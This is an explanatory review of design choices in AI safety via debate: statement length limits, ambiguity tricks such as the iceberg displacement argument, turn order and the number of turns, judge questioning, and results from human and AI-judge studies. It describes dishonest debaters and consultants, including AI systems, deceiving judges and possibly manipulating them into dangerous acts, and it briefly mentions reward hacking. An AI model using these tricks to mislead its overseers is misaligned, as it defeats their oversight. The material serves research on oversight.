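*Talking fast and changing attitudes*, a critique of early research on speaking speed, reports a more tightly controlled experiment in which the relationship between speed and persuasion was more complex and more limited than earlier studies had suggested. Several groups, including Miller and colleagues (1976), had linked fast speech to higher credibility and greater persuasion. The later experiment found no support for the simple explanation that speed persuades by making a speaker seem credible.

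Later studies compared strong and weak arguments. Moore and colleagues (1986) found that fast speech made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, and Smith and Shaffer (1991) reported a similar pattern. This effect would be bad for a debate game because the player with the worse arguments would gain from talking fast.

Smith and Shaffer (1995) compared speech at 180 and 220 words per minute. Listeners distinguished less between strong and weak arguments at the faster speed, whether the topic was moderately or highly relevant to them. The faster speech was more persuasive overall only when the topic was moderately relevant, and this effect seemed to depend on how credible listeners found the speaker.

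Slower speech is not always better, though. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, point out that most earlier experiments compared only two speeds. In six studies with 3,958 participants, they used software to change the speed of a voice without altering its other qualities. Listeners scrutinised the arguments more as speech became faster, up to a point, after which scrutiny levelled off or fell. The researchers suggest that very slow speech bores or tires people, while very fast speech is hard to follow.

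These experiments are only indirect evidence about debates. The listeners heard a persuasive message with no opponent to answer it, and did not have to pick a winner. A written transcript also has no speaking rate, and a judge can reread a difficult sentence.

Judges with limited time can be given more text than they can examine. OpenAI's team wanted judges to read a debate and decide within ten minutes. At 200 words a minute, reading 2,000 words would take all of that time and leave none for thinking. Without a length limit, a dishonest debater could use up the ten minutes with a single statement.

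Irving and colleagues also wanted short statements because they worried that a very capable AI might use text alone to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so the manipulator would need many, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. Games between ordinary people can't really test this idea.

### One refuted point is enough

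The debate game's second defence against volume is the rule that a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. Against 48 claims, the honest debater can ignore 47 and spend the whole eight minutes on the weakest. Short debates depend on this rule, because debaters who had to answer every argument would have to follow every branch of the tree.

The rule also makes it risky for a liar to add claims. Suppose the honest debater has a 30% chance of clearly refuting any one false claim, independently of the others. A liar who makes one false claim gets caught 30% of the time, rising to 83% with five false claims and 97% with ten.

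A length limit would matter much less if judges always applied this rule, but Irving and colleagues feared they might not. A limit also saves the honest debater from searching a huge text for the best point to attack.

The rule can be unfair to an honest debater who makes a small mistake. If he says that something weighs 40 kilograms when it weighs 43, the liar can refute him even if the difference doesn't affect the answer. So judges have to decide whether a refuted point matters, and the liar will insist that it does.

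#### Many weak pieces of evidence

The rule is harder to apply when a strong case consists of many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a photograph was taken in winter. The honest debater points to bare trees, heavy coats, long shadows and three similar clues. If the odds start even and each clue independently doubles the odds of winter, the six clues together make winter 64 times as likely as not.

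The liar can truthfully say that any one of these clues proves very little, since people also wear heavy coats in autumn. If the judge ignores the coats, the odds are still 32 to 1. But a judge who applies the rule mechanically will decide the honest debater has lost.

Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. The honest debater would say that the coats double the odds of winter. The liar would then have to show that the coats don't double the odds, rather than just mention autumn.

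Another suggestion is for one debater to summarise all the evidence and the other to challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly if the pieces combine through a simple operation such as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. For example, the clues in the photograph may not be independent. Bare trees and heavy coats could both be due to a cold November, so doubling the odds for each would count the same evidence twice. People often find such reasoning difficult, and Irving and colleagues want experiments before anyone relies on such debates.

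Even a simple average can take a long debate to settle. If the debaters disagree about the average of a million records, they must halve the set about 20 times to reach a single record. At each step they also have to describe a set of records in terms the judge understands.

### The limits OpenAI tried

OpenAI's team used exact limits in the second half of 2019. In the first format, debaters took turns writing free text. In later, structured rounds, each debater made a main claim, supported it with two to four smaller claims, and then objected to the other's argument. Debaters could also question each other.

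| What the debater wrote | Limit in characters | Roughly, in words |
|---|---|---|
| One statement in a free debate | 350 | 60 |
| A main claim with its two to four supporting claims | 250 | 40 |
| All objections to the opponent's argument | 250 | 40 |
| One question to the opponent | 200 | 35 |
| One answer | 200 | 35 |

The 350-character limit did not make free debates reliable. A liar could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

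The structured rounds had much tighter length limits. A debater who supports a main claim with four others has 250 characters for all five, an average of 50 each. "The displacement of the iceberg increases" is 41 characters long. Debaters could save space by numbering their claims and writing that claim 3 implies claim 4. But if a claim's original wording is vague, a reference to it by number is vague too.

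### How "displacement" changes its meaning

The structured rounds exposed a problem with ambiguity. Suppose a liar argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings. In the first sense, X is true but does not imply Y. In the second, X implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the liar says he meant the first sense. If the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y, the liar says he meant the second. *Writeup* compares this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

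One of OpenAI's physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

An example with made-up numbers shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the air weighs almost nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the iceberg displaces 900 cubic centimetres. If the bubble accounts for 200 of these, the ice below the waterline accounts for the other 700. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the iceberg sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. The water level in the tub stays the same because the total displaced is still 900, though the ice now accounts for all of it.

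| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make a full tub spill over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | 700 | 900 | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | 900 | 900 | No | Yes |

The liar's argument works only if one meaning has a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither does. But the liar never has to defend both steps at once. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the liar talks about the ice. If the honest debater denies that an increase would make the water spill over, the liar talks about the whole iceberg, including the air.

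The phrase is also ambiguous in other ways. The displacement "due to" the iceberg could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water displaced by the iceberg's weight. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air helps hold it up. The debaters might even mean the displacement of air. Three independent choices between two meanings would already give eight versions of the claim.

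#### Why the honest debater cannot repair it

The honest debater could ask what "the iceberg" means. If the liar answers clearly, the honest debater knows which step to attack. But the exchange delays his attack and uses up some of the text that the judge has time to read. The liar may also reply with another vague phrase, which the honest debater would then have to ask about.

The other option is to explain the trick to the judge. The honest debater would have to say that the liar's original argument required the total displacement to increase, whereas he is now defending only an increase for the ice. *Writeup* suggests a wording of about 220 characters. Under a 250-character limit, that leaves only about 30 to explain why the two quantities differ, which took a paragraph and a table above. The judge must also remember how the liar used the phrase in an earlier round. Barnes and Christiano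 report that such explanations might work sometimes but did not seem to work reliably.

The judge also can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater with 50 characters per claim will be ambiguous too. Debaters keep the debate short by picking out one small claim to argue about, but this adds to the difficulty because it leaves behind the surrounding text that might have made the claim's meaning clear.

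A higher limit would probably help with the iceberg, since 500 characters would leave room for the numbers. But it would also give the liar more room for vague phrases, and some things are too big to describe exactly in any text a judge could read. In the 1,000-step calculation, the halfway result might be a table with a million entries. The liar can describe this table only loosely, and many exact tables will fit the description. One may follow from the first half of the calculation, and another may lead to the false final result.

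In the first round, the starting point and the claimed final result are both exact, so in the simplest case one exact table follows from the start and a different one leads to the claimed result. The honest debater can find an entry where the two tables differ and ask the liar for its value. The answer shows which half of the calculation to dispute. But once both ends of the disputed stretch are loose descriptions, an enormous number of tables may be possible at each point, and no practical number of questions will narrow them down.

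OpenAI's trials don't show how much of the ambiguity came from the limit. The team lowered the limit and introduced structured rounds in the same redesign, and the physics concepts were confusing in any case. Researchers could separate these causes by running the same questions in the same format with limits of 250, 500 and 1,000 characters. Barnes and Christiano consider volume and displacement relatively easy concepts for a judge, and expect much worse trouble with unfamiliar ones. To address the ambiguity, their team kept the limits and let debaters cross-examine each other outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to quote.

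## Turn order, number of turns and who speaks last

Two debaters with the same length limit can still have unequal chances if one always speaks after the other. In the cat-or-dog game, Alice describes the green eye before she knows that Bob will call it a blade of grass, while Bob already knows which claim he has to explain away.

### Alternating and simultaneous turns

When turns alternate, each player reads everything the other has said before answering. When turns are simultaneous, both players write their statements for a round without seeing the other's, and the judge then gets both.

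Suppose each player makes three statements. With alternating turns, the second player can answer all three of the first player's statements, but the first player can answer only two of the second player's. With simultaneous turns, each player can answer two, and both final statements go unanswered. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that alternating turns give the second debater an extra attack and a final statement that the first debater cannot refute.

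Alternating turns are still useful. Suppose the judge in the holiday debate can compare any two destinations. If Alice names a mediocre one, Bob can name a better one and win, so Irving and colleagues conclude that Alice can win only by opening with the best. If both had to answer at once, a mediocre destination could beat a worse one. Finding a false count of primes also requires alternating turns, because Bob can't point to the false half until Alice has given a count for each half.

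Going first can help too, because the first speaker may decide what the debate is about. In OpenAI's free-text debates about physics, the liar often broke the problem down misleadingly and then made claims that were each true. With the iceberg, for example, a liar could open by asking how far the ice sinks once the air escapes. The ice does sink, but the water level depends on the weight of the whole iceberg. According to *Writeup*, honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own case.

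Barnes and Christiano's team also worried that whoever spoke first or last would have an advantage. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised a related concern from policy debate, where building a case and attacking one are not equally easy. The team therefore made the rounds symmetrical. Both players write arguments for their own sides at the same time, then write objections to each other's arguments at the same time. Each player builds a case and attacks one, and neither can tailor their argument to the other's.

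This is a sensible design, but Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how much the simultaneous turns helped. Their team changed several other rules in the same redesign.

### Moving second in the digit experiment

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits isolates the effect of turn order because the software played the game in both turn orders. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of digits drawn in white on black. Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen white pixels, then left it unchanged. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

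The players then chose the pixels instead, planning their moves by tree search. They played with and without precommitment, which required the liar to name its false digit in advance.

To find the liar's best choice of digit with precommitment, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if it won any of these games. They averaged three runs per digit because the liar, with nine attempts, would otherwise benefit from random errors in the search. Averaging raised the honest player's win rate with six pixels from 87.7% to 88.9%.

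| Pixels revealed | Who moved first | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with precommitment and to 74.4% without it. Precommitment made the judge's task easier by leaving only two digits to compare. The smaller rise is a better measure of what the players' choice of pixels added, because the judge had to pick from ten digits both with and without debate.

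Moving second helped in every version. With six pixels, it raised the honest player's win rate by 3 percentage points with precommitment and by about 14 without. With four pixels and no precommitment, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of games, barely above the 48.2% the judge scored with random pixels.

Irving and colleagues explain the advantage of moving second with an argument game theorists call strategy stealing. Suppose the honest player has a plan that always wins when it moves first. It can use the same plan when it moves second by ignoring the liar's first pixel, making its own planned opening move, and answering the liar's later moves as planned. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, so the ignored pixel might as well have come last, and a plan that always wins must already allow for any last move. The liar can do the same, so with perfect play, moving second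 is never worse than moving first.

The advantage was probably so much larger without precommitment because a liar with the last move can look at the five pixels already revealed and choose the sixth to suit whichever false digit is closest to winning. A liar who has committed to an 8 must find a pixel that favours an 8. Precommitment limits what the last player can do, so it matters most when turns alternate.

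This may not fully apply to human judges. The classifier received all the pixels at once, so their order could not affect its judgment. The second player's advantage came entirely from having more information when it chose its pixels. A person reads statements one after another and may give too much weight to the first or the last, which could increase or cancel that advantage.

The classifier also had weaknesses. With six pixels and precommitment, successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only white pixels. This rule prevented an honest player from refuting a false 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

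### Whether more turns help

In theory, extra turns let a judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues show this by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*, which takes the question *q* and the debate as input and outputs yes or no. If only Alice speaks, the correct answer is yes when there is some statement *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) outputs yes. One turn is therefore enough for problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check.

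If Bob may reply with a statement *y*, Alice needs an *x* that survives every possible reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another of these symbols and, as far as anyone knows, makes harder problems solvable. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

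Two studies from New York University, one of single-turn debate and one of two-turn debate, found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), fourteen experienced writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. They argued for a correct or an incorrect answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. They earned a bonus of $0.10 whenever a judge chose their correct answer and $0.50 whenever a judge chose their incorrect one, because arguing for a wrong answer is harder.

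The 194 judges each had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and both arguments. The accuracy figures depend on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had often fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the most tempting.

| Wrong answer tempted | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
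|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations helped judges more than the arguments, which did not help at all. Parrish and colleagues suggest the arguments failed because they were independent, so neither exposed the other's faults. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey also said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. The short time limit is a less likely explanation, since pilot judges performed almost the same with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

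In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added replies by hiring ten writers to attack the existing arguments. The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot group of 32. They judged once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, with access to the story and up to five minutes each time. They could also abstain. At first the incentives favoured answering when a judge was at least 60% sure, but the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

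| What judges saw besides the story | Right / wrong, 60% threshold | Right / wrong, 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First quotations | 74.8% / 17.1% | 63.3% / 13.7% |
| All quotations | 74.8% / 17.5% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| First quotations and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% | 60.6% / 13.3% |
| All quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% / 20.7% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments made a significant difference to accuracy. Parrish and colleagues suspect this was because of the questions. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible to some extent. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and most of the counter-arguments addressed the argument they were attacking. The researchers add that debate might still help with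 highly technical questions.

These results are evidence against short debates about stories that the judge can search. They are much weaker evidence about the longer exchanges that Irving and colleagues had in mind. In the second study, nobody answered the counter-arguments, so a liar never had to defend a false claim against an objection. In the puppy debate, Red needed three statements to corner Blue.

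Later tests with AI judges mostly found no effect of extra turns either. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates between language models on nine tasks. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign for debate, but thought that trained debaters might learn to use the extra rounds better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained its debaters, but its judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also reports no effect from changing the number of turns, in preliminary experiments with one small model as the judge.

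An exception comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge's verdicts to train the debaters. When the judge was deliberately weakened, two turns gave better results than one, and three turns (Alice, Bob, Alice) gave the best. With three turns, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a normal judge with two. This fits the idea that debate helps most when judges can't solve the problem themselves. But the third turn also gave Alice the last word, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an extra turn from the advantage of speaking last.

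### The first word against the last

Kenton and colleagues also compared alternating with simultaneous turns and found no significant difference. They concluded that the second speaker's possible advantage was unimportant. That conclusion is too strong if it rests on average accuracy, which can be the same with or without a large order effect. If a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% when he speaks first, the average is 70%, the same as for a judge who is right 70% of the time in either order.

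Carro and colleagues had four language models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, with three turns each and a fifth model as the judge. Alternating turns produced a significant bias towards the second debater. Part of this bias may have come from how positions were assigned. In the alternating debates, one model chose its position and the other had to take the opposite one. The models tended to choose the position the judge seemed likely to prefer over the one they had favoured earlier, and they were less persuasive when they argued against that earlier position. If the model that chose also spoke first, its choice would have helped the second speaker.

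*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found a similar preference in an older model, GPT-3.5, which favoured the side that spoke last when it judged debates.

There is less evidence about human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged written debates about detective stories they had not read. The two sides took turns to describe the case, accuse a suspect and give a rebuttal. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon or extra length, which shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. One trick relied on anchoring, the tendency to judge everything by the first information received. It shifted verdicts by 9.2 points, but this result was not statistically significant on its own.

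The design can't isolate the effect of turn order. The study used four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so any difference between the orders could be due to the stories. Running the same stories again with the speaking order reversed would separate the two effects. It would also be a good test of the OpenAI team's worry about who sets the terms, because the first speaker was the first to describe the case to a judge who knew nothing about it.

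In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI systems discussed a question in turn, and the majority answer became the group's answer. A strong model had more influence when it spoke before two weaker ones than after them, and the group's answers were also more accurate when it spoke first. The study had no judge and no system had to defend a false answer, so it is only weak evidence about the debate game.

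Since the bias may favour either the first or the last speaker, experimenters should collect both statements at the same time and vary which one the judge reads first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous arguments and swapped their order for this reason. Always letting the honest debater speak last would not reliably correct the bias, and it is impossible in real use, when nobody knows who is honest. Statements from alternating turns can't be swapped, because a reply makes no sense before the claim it answers, so experimenters have to run a second debate with the other player starting.

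### When an unanswered point stands

The last word is especially valuable if the judge accepts every point that the opponent leaves unanswered. The debate game depends on a version of this rule, because otherwise the players would have to prove everything they agreed on. In the single-pixel game, a debater who doesn't use a pixel to disprove a claim about a colour in effect concedes it. In OpenAI's 2019 debates, the judge was supposed to assume that a player's argument was correct if the other player could not show a flaw in it.

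The rule that the judge accepts undisputed claims fails for the final statement. Suppose Bob ends a cat-or-dog debate by saying, for the first time, that the animal is wearing a dog licence on its collar. Alice has no turn left to dispute this. If the judge accepts the claim because she didn't, Bob can win with any convincing lie he saves for the end. An honest debater who speaks last would also benefit from holding back his best evidence, and the judge would never hear the reply to it.

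A judge can avoid this by checking how many turns the other debater had left when the claim appeared. If Alice had three more turns and never disputed the licence, she probably expected to lose an argument about it. If she had one turn, she may have needed it for a more important point. If she had none, her silence isn't evidence. Similarly, the 2019 rules let the judge treat a lack of objections as evidence only if the players could have gone on to another round. Even then, an honest debater may stay silent because he knows an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw.

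The rules can also restrict what the last speaker may say. Liu and colleagues let debaters reinterpret earlier evidence in their rebuttals but not introduce anything new. That rule would exclude Bob's dog licence. Simultaneous closing statements would let Alice also make a claim that her opponent has no chance to answer, but they would not stop Bob from lying.

Saving the reveal for the end, as Irving and Askell's version does, also helps in the single-pixel game. If Bob has said where the licence is and that it is silver, Alice can reveal a pixel of brown fur at that spot after he has finished speaking. Under the 2018 rules, she might already have used her only pixel, and Bob could then lie about the licence without risk.

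## What the judge may see and ask

If Bob ends a debate by inventing a dog licence, a judge in the room can ask Alice whether it is there, unlike a judge who reads the transcript a day later. But the judge in the room may also hear Bob hesitate before he invents it, which is a tell. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest reducing such tells by giving judges a finished transcript. When they tried something close to this with experts, the honest debater lost.

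### Two debates about computer science

Irving and Askell describe two informal debates in which the debaters knew theoretical computer science and the judges were laypeople. The debaters could show a snippet of a mathematical definition from Wikipedia, but nothing from a page that answered the question directly.

One debate was about whether P and BPP are probably equal. P is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve efficiently. BPP is the class that an algorithm can solve efficiently if it may flip coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. To limit unintended signs of who was lying, the debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from the one layperson in the room and then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room mistook the liar for the honest debater.

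The layperson had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater did not know what the layperson was thinking, so he never corrected a misunderstanding that Irving and Askell call easy but important. The layperson could see any tells and still chose the liar, so a judge who watches but hardly speaks may have the drawbacks of both arrangements. The result is also weak evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the honest debater never learned what he had to explain.

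The other debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability. The task is to decide whether a formula with *N* variables, each true or false, can be made true by any combination of their values. Red, the liar, claimed that a quantum computer needs about *N*² steps. Blue, who was honest, said that it probably needs at least 2^(*cN*) steps, with *c* between 1/10 and 1/2. Nobody has proved the answer, but the two debaters privately agreed on it.

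This time a judge could comment and ask questions throughout. The debate was limited to 3,000 words, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. Several other people then read the transcript, with instructions to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on it, and every judge picked Blue.

### How the quantum debate came down to one calculation

The judge began by asking what the terms meant and whether Red and Blue were giving the same answer. One debater explained that *N*² is only 10,000 for 100 variables, while the other number is too big to write. With *c* at 1/2, that number is about 1.1 quadrillion. The layperson in the debate about P and BPP never got such a correction.

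Next, the debaters asked the judge what they should argue about. Blue had cited Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that takes 2^(*N*/2) steps, and a proof that no quantum algorithm limited to trying inputs and looking at the result can beat it. Red said Shor's algorithm, which is actually a method for factoring large numbers, was much faster. Blue was happy to discuss it, since he thought no such search method existed and Red would have to describe one. The judge agreed.

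Red described a procedure that starts with every variable at zero, lets the variables drift, and constantly checks that the computer is either still at zero or has found a solution. Blue misread this at first and admitted it. He then objected that the constant checking would hold the computer at zero. Red answered that everyday intuitions are unreliable in quantum physics. The judge thought this was a weak reply from someone who supposedly had a compelling argument.

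The judge then asked Blue whether Red would win if Red's calculation was right, and Blue said yes. The debate now depended on one calculation, although Blue couldn't yet say where it went wrong. Blue pressed Red for the exact operation that the computer performs at each step. Red stayed vague, and the judge, by now out of their depth, asked for a piece of evidence or a simple claim that would settle the debate.

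Every state of a quantum computer has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of finding the computer in that state. Red eventually committed to a rule that, at each step, moved a little amplitude from the starting state to the solution, in proportion to the amplitude the solution already had. Blue then used his sentence from Wikipedia, which says that the probabilities of all outcomes always add up to 1.

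Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the solution has an amplitude of 0.1 and the starting state has about 0.995, so that their squares add up to 1. If the step moves a tenth of the solution's amplitude, the new values are 0.11 and 0.985. Their squares add up to 0.982, so almost 2% of the probability has disappeared. Red replied that the computer measures and rescales after each step. Blue answered that the contradiction arises before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit.

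Blue also made a mistake that nobody pointed out. He added the amount to the starting state instead of subtracting it, which in the example makes the squares add up to 1.022. Red's rule is impossible either way, but a more skilled liar could have attacked the mistake, and a judge who treats one refuted point as decisive might then have ruled against Blue.

Two debates on different questions don't support strong conclusions. Blue had the last word, and the later readers' verdicts were not independent because they could see the first judge's sceptical remarks to Red. Irving and Askell admit that the check for tells was far from perfect, and they offer the transcript as an example, not as data.

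### The New York University study

Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and colleagues at New York University ran into the same difficulty in the pilots for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They let the debaters take turns, without input from the judge, until both agreed to stop. Judges stayed confused about basic points, and debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted an argument. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early because they overestimated the strength of their case. In the main study, which ran from February to August 2023, the judge therefore took a turn in every round.

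Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. The questions came from the collection of stories that Parrish and colleagues used, but this time the judge could not read the story. The researchers chose questions that careful readers all got right but hurried readers usually got wrong, and that took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer.

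The judge first said how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time, and the judge saw them only after both debaters had submitted, because liars often took longer to write. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. A debater's turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Participants learned who the others were only after they had filled in a form following the debate.

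The judge's score depended on *p*, the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and on *t*, the number of times the judge had chosen to continue:

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who ends at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, before the deduction for length. On average, judges do best by reporting how sure they are. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the extra deduction even if it raises that figure by only two percentage points.

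### Consultancy: questions without an opponent

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the total limits per round are the same in both formats. Consultancy represents a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which an AI system learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the system may learn only to sound right.

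This comparison is harsh, because a real system may be right much more than half the time. But it shows how far a judge gets with questions alone.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters per round from the debaters or consultant | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
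| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The consultancies did not begin until June, by which time the group of participants had changed. After the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the result was still just significant (*p* = 0.049). They estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

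Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. Debate judges were better calibrated than consultancy judges, but still overconfident at the top of the scale: when they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. Consultancy judges scored below −1 on average, and they could have scored −1 by answering 50% and stopping immediately. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

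Judges had only about a tenth less to read in a debate than in a consultancy. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but each debate round contained more text.

A lone adviser can leave judges less accurate than they were without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. But debate may not help with every kind of question. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael cautioned that his study used only one type of task and noted that Google DeepMind had not found positive results on several others.

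#### The same question in both formats

A debate and a consultancy covered the same question. Michael and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it isn't a typical case. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story, sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans.

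The judge at first gave the false answer a 70% chance of being right, complaining that the honest debater's evidence did not mention weapons. The honest debater pointed out that it did. The judge apologised ("not sure where I was mentally last week") and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves, in a stolen car, an invoice taken from the Cubans. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

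In the consultancy, the judge questioned a dishonest consultant over eleven statements. The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, and asked what a dishonest debater would quote to support the other answer. The consultant said that the Cubans get arrested, dismissed this as weak evidence, and never mentioned the invoice in the car. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something but still chose the false answer, with 60% confidence.

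Those were good questions, but the judge could not ask about an invoice in a car without knowing it existed. In feedback sessions, participants worked out better ways to question a consultant. One was to ask for evidence against the other answer, because a consultant asked for evidence supporting it can always claim that the story contains none. Another was to pick a quotation and ask for the lines around it. They also warned judges not to trust a consultant just for being responsive, since a dishonest consultant gains by seeming helpful.

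#### How judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each wrong verdict. There were about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and each could have several causes. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument.

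Judges misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the debates they judged wrongly, so letting judges ask questions does not prevent the mistake that spoiled the debate about P and BPP. A misunderstanding can be corrected only if the judge suspects it and asks, or says enough for the honest debater to notice it.

Letting the judge end the debate caused some errors. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. This seems easy to do, and a fixed number of rounds avoids the problem altogether.

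### Fixed and interactive debates

Every debate in the main New York University study included questions, so the study can't show how much they contributed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with and without questions, using AI systems as the debaters. Twenty-one human judges decided 47 questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per statement. In the fixed version, the judge read the transcript at the end. In the interactive version, the judge could also write to the debaters between rounds.

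The judges were equally accurate in both versions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Debate also beat consultancy in both versions, which suggests that having an opponent matters more than letting the judge ask questions. With only 47 questions, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

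The errors help to explain the result. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater chose poor quotations. Failure to answer the judge's concerns contributed to only 5%. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Judges who are waiting for a decisive quotation have little to ask, because they don't know what it says.

The quantum debate was different because the judge did not understand the terms of the dispute. Questions probably help most with such subjects, and much less with stories anyone can follow. Khan and colleagues also could not measure the harm that live judging can do in a trial with people, because their AI debaters had no voices or faces to give them away.

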